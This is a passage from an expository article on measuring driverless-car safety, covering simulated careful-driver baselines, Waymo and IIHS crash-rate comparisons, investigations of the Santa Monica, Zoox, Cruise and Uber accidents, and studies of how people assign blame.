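The same thing would happen with the child who appears 20 metres ahead. If a driverless car passes a row of parked cars at 50 km/h, NIEON also starts at 50 km/h and might well hit the child. The car would then compare well with the simulated driver, even though an attentive human might have been driving at 30 km/h and stopped. Anyone who uses this comparison to judge a real accident, such as the one in which a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, California, should therefore ask separately whether the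 car's speed was reasonable.

In another respect, NIEON is a very demanding standard. Olleja describes it as "superhuman" because no real driver is always looking at the source of danger, and Scanlon and colleagues agree that no such person exists. A car could react less well than NIEON and still be safer than the average driver. It could also match NIEON's reactions but drive too fast.

A reference driver that chose its own speed would not inherit the policy's speed, but someone would have to decide how slowly a careful person drives past parked cars. Recordings of real drivers could show how fast people usually pass them, but not whether that speed is careful enough.

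### Using a range of drivers

Comparison with a single reference driver gives a yes-or-no answer even when the result is very close. If a child appears 20 metres ahead of a car doing 40 km/h, the simulated careful driver hits the child at about 13 km/h. A person who reached the brake a tenth of a second sooner would stop in time. The model therefore classifies the collision as "unavoidable" based on a difference in reaction time much smaller than the normal variation between people.

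In *Fractional Collisions*, Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues (2025) instead simulate a conflict with a range of human reaction times and weight each outcome by its probability. All four authors work for Nuro, a company that develops driverless vehicles. In one example, a cyclist rides out in front of a car. Half of the weighted outcomes are harmless, 30% involve property damage and 20% involve an injury, so the conflict counts as half a collision.

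The researchers checked the method on more than 300 collisions and near-collisions from everyday driving and dashboard cameras. The predicted number of collisions was within 1% of the actual number, although errors in individual cases could have cancelled out.

They then put Nuro's software in the responder's place. It had 75% fewer collisions than the people in the recordings, and fractional collisions fell by 62%. We should expect a large reduction in the first comparison, since the sample includes collisions caused partly by somebody's unusually slow reaction. Almost any substitute driver would do better in those cases.

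Even with a spread of reaction times, each study needs a rule for when the clock starts. Roy-Singh and colleagues start it when a responder could first have identified the conflict, and people check the moments their software picks. For U-turns, Tran and colleagues start it when a corner of the oncoming car crosses into the tested car's side of the road, although an alert driver might have noticed the car turning before that. At 50 km/h, starting the clock half a second earlier gives the driver another seven metres.

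Zanardi, Censi and colleagues (2023), in *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles’ Riskiness*, use no reference driver. They take recordings of ordinary trips and make the other road users behave progressively worse. For example, they might distract the driver behind for one second, then two, then three. The *safety margin* is the smallest amount of misbehaviour that would make a collision reasonably likely. Two of the five authors work for the reinsurance company Swiss Re, which has an interest in scoring cars whose software it cannot inspect.

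If the car's policy is secret, nobody outside the company can simulate how it would have reacted. Zanardi and colleagues therefore calculate the margin twice, once assuming the car did not react and once assuming it reacted as well as possible. Suppose the car could tolerate one second of distraction without reacting and three seconds with the best reaction. The true margin should then lie between one and three seconds, unless the car's actual reaction was worse than not reacting.

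The method uses ordinary trips, so it does not need a sample of crashes. It also accounts for the car's speed and following distance, which affect the margin even when the car does not react. But the score depends on both how the car drives and where it drives, so a small margin may be due to dangerous streets as well as poor driving. To compare two companies' driving policies, an insurer would still have to test them in similar traffic.

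## Crash records from driverless fleets

Unlike the Chandler simulations, real crash records include crashes that only a machine would cause. But a fleet's crash rate also depends on where and when its cars drive, so researchers estimate how often human drivers would crash in the same places at the same times.

### Adjusting for where and when a fleet drives

Suppose human drivers crash once per million miles on easy roads and four times per million on hard ones, and do half their driving on each. A driverless fleet has a lower crash rate on both kinds of road, but does 90% of its driving on hard ones:

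| | Easy roads | Hard roads | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, half on each | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Fleet, 90% on hard roads | 0.8 | 3 | 2.78 |
| Humans, if 90% on hard roads | 1 | 4 | 3.7 |

The fleet's overall rate is 11% higher than the humans' actual rate, but 25% lower than the rate they would have on the fleet's mix of roads. (Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.)

Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, made this adjustment for Waymo's fleet. All five authors worked for the company. They divided three counties into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated the human crash rate in each:

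adjusted human rate = the sum, over all cells, of the human crash rate in the cell × the share of the fleet's miles driven there

In San Francisco, the adjustment raised the human rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, or 38%. It raised the rate by 14% in the Phoenix area and 21% in Los Angeles. For serious-injury crashes, it raised the rate by 47% in San Francisco but hardly changed it in Los Angeles.

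Adjusting for where a fleet drives can also make it look worse. Most of Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes. The citywide crash rate for human drivers would have been too easy a benchmark at that stage.

Chen and colleagues adjusted for time of day separately because their main traffic data were annual averages. Waymo's cars drove 40.5% of their San Francisco miles between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% for human drivers in 2016. Adjusting for this difference raised the human rate of police-reported crashes by 7%. A later study by Scanlon and colleagues used more detailed traffic data to adjust for place, hour and day of the week together. The hours after midnight are easy to overlook in an average because, according to Waymo, people drive only 1.5% of their miles between midnight and 4 a.m. Waymo's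 fleet drives about four times that share overnight.

These methods treat a car's location as part of its environment. This is not always right, because although passengers decide where most trips begin and end, the policy usually determines the route. If a driverless car takes a longer route to avoid a dangerous neighbourhood, the adjustment lowers the human benchmark, and the car gets no credit for its caution. It does get credit if it avoids a single dangerous junction by using another street in the same cell.

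### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
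| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The fleet had about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected at the rate for human drivers. The reduction was 90% in San Francisco but only 65% in Los Angeles.

The Waymo crash data come from reports that companies must file with the US road-safety regulator. The crash rates for human drivers come from police records and official traffic estimates for passenger vehicles on the same types of road, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts these rates for location using Chen and colleagues' method, but not for time of day.

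The human rate counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has the same record as either of them. Comparing it with the rate of one crash per 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous as the human drivers.

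People also fail to report many crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to police, so it divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be about 74%. The correction makes the estimated reduction larger, but most of the difference remains without it.

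Scanlon and colleagues, using 127 million miles of data and the fuller adjustment for time, also found 82% fewer injury crashes (95% confidence interval: 77% to 88%). For serious or fatal injuries, the reduction was 90% (78% to 100%). Such intervals mainly reflect chance variation in crash counts. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot easily calculate the uncertainty in the under-reporting correction, which comes from a national estimate and may not fit every city.

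Waymo's fleet has driven too few miles for a reliable comparison based on deaths alone. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, put the US average at about one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, 271 million miles would produce fewer than four deaths. They also warn that a faulty software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes across a whole fleet. A good record under earlier software would not rule this out, and Waymo's figures combine all the versions it has used.

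### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). To account for under-reporting, the researchers read the companies' crash descriptions and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total. This left 22% of the 736 driverless and supervised crashes they assessed.

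Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. In Austin its rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure comes from only two crashes. The researchers still used Waymo's own mileage, and they could not make the same comparison for other companies, which publish little or no mileage.

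The study's human benchmark covered whole urban areas and did not adjust for where the cars drove within them. Waymo's San Francisco service was mostly within the city, while the benchmark also included Oakland and other surrounding places. If crashes are more common in dense areas there, as they usually are elsewhere, the study probably understates Waymo's advantage in San Francisco.

Teoh and colleagues also found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. An empty car has no occupants to injure, though it can still injure people outside it. Crashes caused only property damage 81% of the time when the Waymo car was empty, compared with 55% when it was occupied. So part of the reduction in injuries comes from empty seats rather than better driving. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by a similar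 percentage. This is good evidence that empty seats do not explain most of the improvement.

### All crashes or only at-fault crashes?

In August 2026, a driver in Denver hit a Waymo car from behind. The company said its car was yielding to a pedestrian, and police cited the other driver for following too closely (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). This crash adds to Waymo's count of all crashes but not to its count of at-fault crashes.

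Leaving out such crashes removes many that the car could not have prevented. It can also make a difference between two drivers clearer, much as removing impossible tasks does for software agents. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor to only 10 of the 64 crashes. They did not classify the human crashes in this way, but we can make a rough estimate. US crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so if each has one driver who contributed most, that driver accounts for 1 in 1.8 of the vehicles:

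| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Humans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| As main contributor | 0.20 | 2.26 | −91% |
| Not as main contributor | 1.08 | 1.80 | −40% |

If other people's mistakes were a fixed hazard, Waymo's cars should crash because of them about as often as human drivers do on the same roads. The estimated 40% reduction suggests that the cars avoid some of these mistakes, although differences in the roads or in how the researchers judged the crashes could also explain it. A count of at-fault crashes would not show whether a car was unusually good or bad at avoiding other people's mistakes.

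Insurance claims are another way to count crashes by fault. A person who makes a liability claim is asking the other side to pay for damage or injury, so claims should be more common when the insured driver seems responsible, though a claim is not a finding of fault. Waymo cites a study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re in which Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a later study, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

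The first study's human benchmark used claims rates by policyholders' zip codes, weighted by where Waymo's cars drove. The match is only approximate because people often crash outside their own neighbourhood. Chen and colleagues add that the study did not adjust for road type.

The later study also addressed what Koopman and Widen call a *risk subsidy*. A driverless fleet may look safer than human drivers because its cars have better equipment, such as automatic emergency braking, even if the software drives worse than a person would in the same car. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo's reductions were still 86% and 90%, so newer equipment seems to explain only a small part of the difference. But the people in this comparison were driving their own cars, so the study did not compare a person and the software in identical vehicles.

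### Crashes that a car provokes

The main objection to at-fault counts is that a car can contribute to crashes without being blamed for them. Suppose it often brakes hard for no good reason. The drivers who hit it from behind may have been following too closely, and the police may cite them, but a car that drove more smoothly would have avoided some of those crashes.

Teoh and colleagues found that, in two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second result is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase, but it is still evidence against the idea that Waymo's cars get hit from behind much more often than other cars. Sudden braking may still have caused some crashes, since the cars might have been hit even less often if they had braked more gently.

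Waymo's larger data set shows a similar weakness. The fleet had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 expected for human drivers. This is the smallest reduction for any crash type Waymo lists, and these crashes make up nearly half of the fleet's injury crashes. The reduction for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96%. The front-to-rear figure combines crashes where the Waymo car hit someone with crashes where someone hit it, so it cannot show how much the car's braking contributed.

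Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined who struck whom for all the companies that report crashes, including those that publish no mileage. The method, called *quasi-induced exposure*, assumes that cars get struck in proportion to how much they drive. The number of times a fleet gets struck then serves as a substitute for miles:

striking ratio = times the fleet struck another vehicle ÷ times another vehicle struck the fleet

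For human drivers as a whole, the ratio in rear-end crashes is 1, because each crash has one striking driver and one struck driver. For driverless cars in the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang found a ratio of 0.121, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.23.

A fleet can improve this ratio by provoking crashes. A fleet that strikes two cars and is struck by ten has a ratio of 0.2. If abrupt braking causes ten more drivers to hit its cars, the ratio falls to 0.1, and the fleet looks twice as good despite being in more crashes. Jang acknowledges this bias but sees no sign of it in the data, because driverless cars struck from behind were stationary at impact less often than human-driven ones (52% against 65%). This is weak evidence, since a car that has just braked hard may well still be moving when the driver behind hits it.

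Fault labels can also reflect who wrote the report. Jang used a language model to classify which vehicle struck the other, based on the companies' descriptions. The contact points recorded on the reports showed the driverless car as the striking vehicle in 26 cases, but the model labelled it that way in only seven of them. Jang attributes this to the influence of the companies' framing on the model, even though its instructions were to rely only on where the vehicles touched. People who judge fault from the same descriptions might make similar mistakes.

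An all-crash count avoids these judgements and includes crashes in which a driver runs into a car that brakes abruptly. It seems better for estimating a fleet's overall effect on safety, while an at-fault count may be more useful for finding software faults. Waymo's all-crash comparison still leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because the police data used for comparison do not count untouched vehicles. If a Waymo car stopped suddenly and two cars behind it swerved into each other, the comparison would not include the crash. Crash counts also miss hazards that lead to no recorded collision. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) gives the examples of blocking emergency vehicles, passing school buses and parking in bike lanes.

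### Safer than people, but how close to the best?

A fleet's crash record shows how its risk compares with that of human drivers, but not with that of the best achievable policy. In the example with easy and hard roads, the fleet had 2.78 crashes per million miles and humans would have had 3.7 on the same mix. If the best achievable policy would have had 2.6, the fleet would be close to the lowest achievable rate. If it would have had 0.5, most of the fleet's crashes would be excess risk. The fleet's crash counts are the same in both cases, so driving more miles would not distinguish them.

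The human benchmark also includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, as Teoh and colleagues point out. Waymo says a crash rate for sober drivers would be valuable but hard to calculate, because nobody has good local figures for how many miles people drive while impaired. Even if careful, sober drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would be about 64% lower than theirs.

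Driverless cars can be much safer than human drivers and still pose an easily avoidable danger. Koopman and Widen imagine that driverless cars cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, but that every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. The cars would compare very well with human drivers, even though stopping at the signs could have prevented all the remaining deaths.

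## Investigations of individual driverless-car accidents

Investigators explain a particular crash by reconstructing it from video, vehicle logs and physical evidence, and then asking who could have acted differently and when. A fleet's crash rate cannot provide this explanation. In the United States, two federal bodies investigate driverless-car crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, looks for defects and can order a recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for causes and makes recommendations, but cannot enforce them.

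### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on Friday 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school. It then turned left and drove north at 17 mph. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet before it.

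Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and ran into the road through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

The two federal accounts differ on whether the stopped vehicles were double-parked. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the regulator's investigation, describes several double-parked vehicles and a child running out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, which has video from the car and from a school surveillance camera, describes a queue at a stop sign. A row of double-parked cars is a clearer sign that children are getting out, so this affects how much caution we should expect from a driver. But NHTSA also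 mentions other children and a crossing guard nearby, which would have been a warning in either case.

### Faster reactions or a lower speed?

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It also says its model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, but the post does not show the calculation. If the estimate is right, the car's quick reaction greatly reduced the force of the impact.

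Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful driver would have been more cautious before the girl came into view. He argues that a child stepping out between cars is a normal event at school drop-off. He compares Waymo's claim to its NIEON model, the always-attentive driver from the Chandler simulations, which starts at the car's approach speed. He thinks such models are useful but cannot show whether the car should already have slowed down.

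Waymo's own figures allow a rough check of how much a lower speed would have helped. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over the same distance, whatever speed it started from. Between the start of braking and the impact, the Waymo car's fell by:

17² − 6² = 253

A car that braked from the same place and equally hard would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been approaching at less than √253, or about 15.9 mph. At 15 mph, the limit that had applied 40 feet earlier, it would have stopped roughly a third of a metre short of her. The true margin would probably be a little larger, because a slower car also covers less ground before it starts to brake.

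The same figures imply that the modelled human started braking only about 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo car, if both braked at 7.6 metres per second squared. That delay accounts for the whole difference between hitting the girl at 14 mph and at 6 mph. Both Waymo and Koopman could therefore be right, since the car may have reacted better than a person would have at 17 mph, and a driver who approached 2 mph slower might not have hit her at all.

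This does not establish that 15 mph was the right speed. Had the girl appeared a metre closer, 15 mph would also have been too fast. The car was already travelling 8 mph below the limit, so it does not quite fit Koopman's picture of a robot obliviously driving at the posted speed, but it had recently turned a corner and may still have been speeding up. To judge how cautious it was, investigators would need to know whether it was responding to the children and the queue, and how fast careful people drive along that street at drop-off time.

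Koopman also says that Waymo should arguably have kept its cars away from school drop-offs, given the trouble they were already having with school buses. That would widen the set of allowed policies to include refusing some trips as well as driving more slowly. Refusing this trip would have prevented the collision, but the passenger would have had to get to the school some other way, perhaps with a less attentive human driver.

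NHTSA opened investigation PE26001 on 28 January to determine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby. The agency said it would examine how Waymo's software is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether it keeps to speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. The investigation therefore covers more than whether the car could have stopped once it detected the girl.

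No finding has followed so far. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), published on 9 November, mentioned the investigation without reporting an outcome. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary report in March. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, estimates that the board takes 12 to 24 months to produce a final report, which would put this one between early 2027 and early 2028.

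### The Zoox car door

Six days before the Santa Monica collision, a driverless taxi from Zoox, which Amazon owns, hit the opening door of a parked Cadillac in San Francisco. The Cadillac's driver, a street-outreach worker named Jamel Durden, was getting out at the end of his break. His manager told Mission Local (2026) that the collision smashed Durden's hand and left him with neck and back pain. Zoox said its vehicle did not strike Durden himself. It said he "suddenly opened" the door, and the robotaxi tried to avoid it "but contact was unavoidable".

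Koopman makes the same objection here. A careful driver who saw someone in a parked car, or saw a car that had just parked in a busy shopping district, might slow down or move over within the lane. Moving over could matter more than slowing down, because a vehicle that passes far enough away will miss the door however late it reacts. Durden had apparently been in the car during his break, so the robotaxi's sensors may have been able to detect him.

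The published evidence is too limited to settle the matter. Neither Zoox's statement nor the press reports give the robotaxi's speed or its distance from the Cadillac, so they don't allow the kind of check that Waymo's figures do. Zoox said it would show the video to regulators but not to the public. O'Kane (2026) reported in *San Francisco Police Department investigating Zoox collision with a parked car* that the police would not release their report while their investigation was open.

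Koopman also objects to "suddenly", a word that both companies used. He asks how else a pedestrian could plausibly appear from behind an SUV.

### Two stages in the Cruise accident

Sometimes the source of the risk changes partway through an accident. On the night of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco was crossing a street against the signal. She had passed through the lane of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had stopped in the next lane. A human driver in a Nissan hit her there and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which ran into her and stopped. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

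Exponent, an engineering firm, analysed the accident for Cruise, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel published the analysis with its own report in January 2024. In the first stage, the Cruise car was responding to a conflict that others had created. It hit the woman at about 19 mph, after barely starting to brake. Once she had landed in front of it, no driver could have done much.

The answer is less clear if we start a few seconds earlier, when the light had turned green and both cars were driving across the junction towards a pedestrian still in the far crosswalk. A cautious driver in the Cruise car's position might have held back, even though the pedestrian had left the Cruise car's lane. As in Santa Monica, the dispute is over how much a careful driver should anticipate.

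The second stage hardly depends on the choice of reference driver. The car had stopped and could have prevented the dragging by staying where it was. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying put. One of the car's cameras had a view of the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

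| | First impact | Dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Who created the danger | The Nissan's driver and the pedestrian | The Cruise car |
| Time available | Very little once she was in the lane | The car had already stopped |
| Action that would have prevented it | Perhaps slowing down earlier | Staying still |

In policy testing, the Cruise car's decision to pull over counts as a fault, because until then the car could surely have avoided further harm. Judging the accident as a whole would hide this, since anyone who asked only whether the car could have avoided hitting the woman might blame the environment for nearly everything, including the dragging.

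The injuries are harder to divide than the decisions, because the Nissan, the first impact with the Cruise car and the dragging may each have contributed to the same wounds. A court or an insurer might need medical evidence to separate their effects.

Pulling over after a collision is often sensible, since a stationary car can block traffic or an ambulance. The rule may well have reduced risk in most minor collisions. But it relied on the car correctly identifying what it had hit, and a mistake could do very serious harm. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars the following month and changed how they respond after a crash.

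### Causes behind the driving in Tempe

Investigators can also look further back than the drive itself. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental software, with a human operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over when necessary. The NTSB published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. It reconstructed the last few seconds:

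| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car first detected Herzberg, while travelling at about 44 mph |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised the danger but held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 seconds | It sounded a warning and began to slow gently |
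| 0 seconds | The car hit her at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

The car had plenty of time to stop at the start. At this speed it covers more than 100 metres in 5.6 seconds, while the Japanese careful-driver model would need less than 50 metres to react and stop. Even with 1.2 seconds left, immediate full braking would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 10 mph at best, though real brakes take a moment to reach full force. A test based only on whether the car could still have avoided a collision at that point would have given a negative result, without accounting for the chance that she would have survived the slower impact.

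Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. The operator was watching a television programme on a phone. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Uber had other chances to prevent the death, long before that night:

- The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the accident with that system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.
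- Uber had previously put two people in each test car, but had reduced this to one.
- Its managers could check recordings of the operators for signs of distraction, but rarely did.
- Its self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

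These findings show that the line between policy and environment depends on whose choices we are examining. For the driving software, a distracted operator is part of the environment. But Uber chose the software, hired the operator and decided how closely to supervise the work, so it controlled much of what the software could not. An investigation that examined only the driving policy would treat Uber's decisions as fixed conditions, as the calculation at the snowy junction treated the bald tyres.

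The further back an investigation looks for causes, the less certain the links become. Volvo's simulations are fairly direct evidence that its emergency braking would have helped. It is much harder to show that a safety manager would have kept the braking system on or noticed the operator's phone. Changes further back can still be the most valuable, since better supervision would have protected people on every test drive, not only this one.

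### From one accident to a whole fleet

A good investigation can reveal a mechanism that crash counts would miss, such as a car mistaking a frontal collision for a side impact. It can also identify precautions that someone could have taken. But it cannot show how often the mechanism causes harm, because investigators choose cases where something went wrong. A single event reveals little about frequency. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, a tenfold range.

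For the Santa Monica accident, the missing figure is how often Waymo's cars pass schools without hitting anyone. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had driven through a school zone and how many times it had picked up or dropped off passengers in one. Waymo's reply reproduces these questions, but the public copy does not include the answers.

Repeated incidents are better evidence of a problem with the policy than a single one, which might be a freak event. Claims Journal reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars breaking the law around school buses. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025, but in November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry because most of the incidents on its list had happened after the company said the fix was complete. Many similar incidents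 on different streets suggest that the software is at fault.

Waymo has said that its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers do. Koopman replies that the available data suggest they are perhaps ten times worse. A list of violations alone cannot settle that disagreement, because calculating a violation rate also requires a count of the buses that the cars passed correctly.

### Hindsight and control of the evidence

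People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was. Kamin and Rachlinski tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) by asking people whether a city should have paid for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those who judged the decision in advance thought the precaution was worthwhile, while 57% of those who learned that a flood had happened thought the city had been negligent not to take it.

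The calculation for Santa Monica has the same weakness, because 15 mph looks like an obvious choice only to someone who knows where the girl ran out. To reduce this problem, investigators could show reviewers the video up to the moment before she appeared, mixed with recordings of uneventful school mornings, and ask how fast the car should be going in each. NHTSA has asked Waymo for 30 seconds of video before each reported contact, which would be long enough for this test.

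The company that operates the car also controls much of the evidence. After its accident, Cruise showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging began, and its written report to NHTSA omitted the dragging. Anyone who relied on these accounts would have known only about the first stage, in which a human driver created the danger. In 2024, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000.

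An accurate report can also omit important facts. Waymo's crash report on Santa Monica, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), lists a speed of 6 mph and describes hard braking. The published version mentions neither the car's 17-mph approach speed nor the school. Early news reports can be wrong too. Fox 5 DC's *Waymo vehicle hits child in Santa Monica* described the child as unharmed, but the NTSB later recorded minor injuries.

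The NTSB has footage from the school camera, which Waymo does not control. Investigators may be able to use it to check the car's speed and the girl's path, but they will still need Waymo's logs to find out whether the software had recognised the queue of cars as a place where a child might step out.

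## Surveys of how people assign blame

An investigation can establish what a driver could have done, but jurors and the public also form views about who deserves blame. If their judgments matched the formal measures, they would blame a driver only to the extent that a better choice would have helped. Psychologists test this by asking people to judge short films or invented stories and changing one detail at a time.

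### Imagining the event without its cause

The most precise evidence comes from films of billiard balls. Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, propose that people judge whether a ball caused something by mentally replaying the event without it. The main quantity in their model is:

strength of a ball as a cause = the probability that the result would have been different without it, given what actually happened

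Nobody can be sure how the replay would go, so the model adds small random errors to the other ball's imagined path and runs the replay many times.

In one experiment, 82 people watched 18 clips in which ball A hits ball B, and B then goes through a gate or misses it. They rated each clip on a slider from −100 (A prevented B from going through) to 100 (A caused B to go through). In a separate part, they rated how likely B would have been to go through if A had not been there.

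Some of the clips were identical except for what would have happened without A. In two of them, A knocks B away from the gate in the same way, but in one a brick blocks B's original path. Participants thought A had prevented B from going through only when the brick was out of the way. A theory that considered only the balls' actual movements could not explain the difference.

Across the clips, the average answers to the two questions correlated at 0.92 among people who judged causes first and 0.99 among those who judged them second (1 would be a perfect match). The second group had an advantage because they had already seen each clip without ball A. But in a preliminary study, where separate groups of 41 people answered the two questions, the correlation was still 0.96. These correlations compare group averages, so individuals may follow the model less closely.

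When people judge what caused an event, they seem to imagine that particular event again, using everything they learned from watching it. In the experiments reported in *What would have happened?*, a block in front of a gate sometimes moved, so a forecast could differ from a judgement made with hindsight. The hindsight judgements were needed to explain what people said about causes.

Asking what would have happened without the supposed cause works less well for cars. A collision could not have happened without the car, so this test would make every driver a cause of every collision they were in. To judge the driving, people have to imagine a different driver in the same car, and their answer may depend on how good that driver is.

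### Drivers who could do little or nothing

Awad, Levine and six colleagues (2020) ran five studies using short written stories about cars that kill pedestrians. In the first three, participants rated how blameworthy each party was and how much it had caused the death, both on 100-point scales. The two ratings were similar, so the researchers combined them.

Some of the 779 people in the second study read about a fully automated car that could have swerved to save a pedestrian but did not. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports an average rating of 75.6 for the car or its manufacturer and 32.6 for the person inside, who had no control. Participants did not excuse the passenger completely, but part of the 32.6 may reflect a reluctance to use the bottom of the scale, since drivers who had done nothing wrong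 in other stories still got 22 to 24.

Blame also falls when a situation is merely difficult. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, ran two studies, with 198 and 317 participants. Each person read several stories about a human driver or about a machine, and in every story the driver's mistake led to a crash. Some situations were simple and some were complex. The second study added novel ones, such as having to cross the centre line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle. Its average ratings per story were:

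| Situation | Difficulty | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 38 | 73 |
| Novel | 47 | 61 |
| Complex | 55 | 47 |

Blame was much lower in complex situations than in simple ones, by about 1.6 times the standard deviation of people's scores. Each kind of situation had its own stories, so complexity may not be the only reason for the difference. Even in the complex situations, people still gave drivers nearly half of the maximum blame.

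*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) examined cars that do much of the driving but need a person to take over in an emergency, a task that automation makes harder. Participants recognised that the driver was less able to avoid the crash, but still put most of the blame on the driver. They may have reduced the driver's blame somewhat, since a reduced share can still be the largest.

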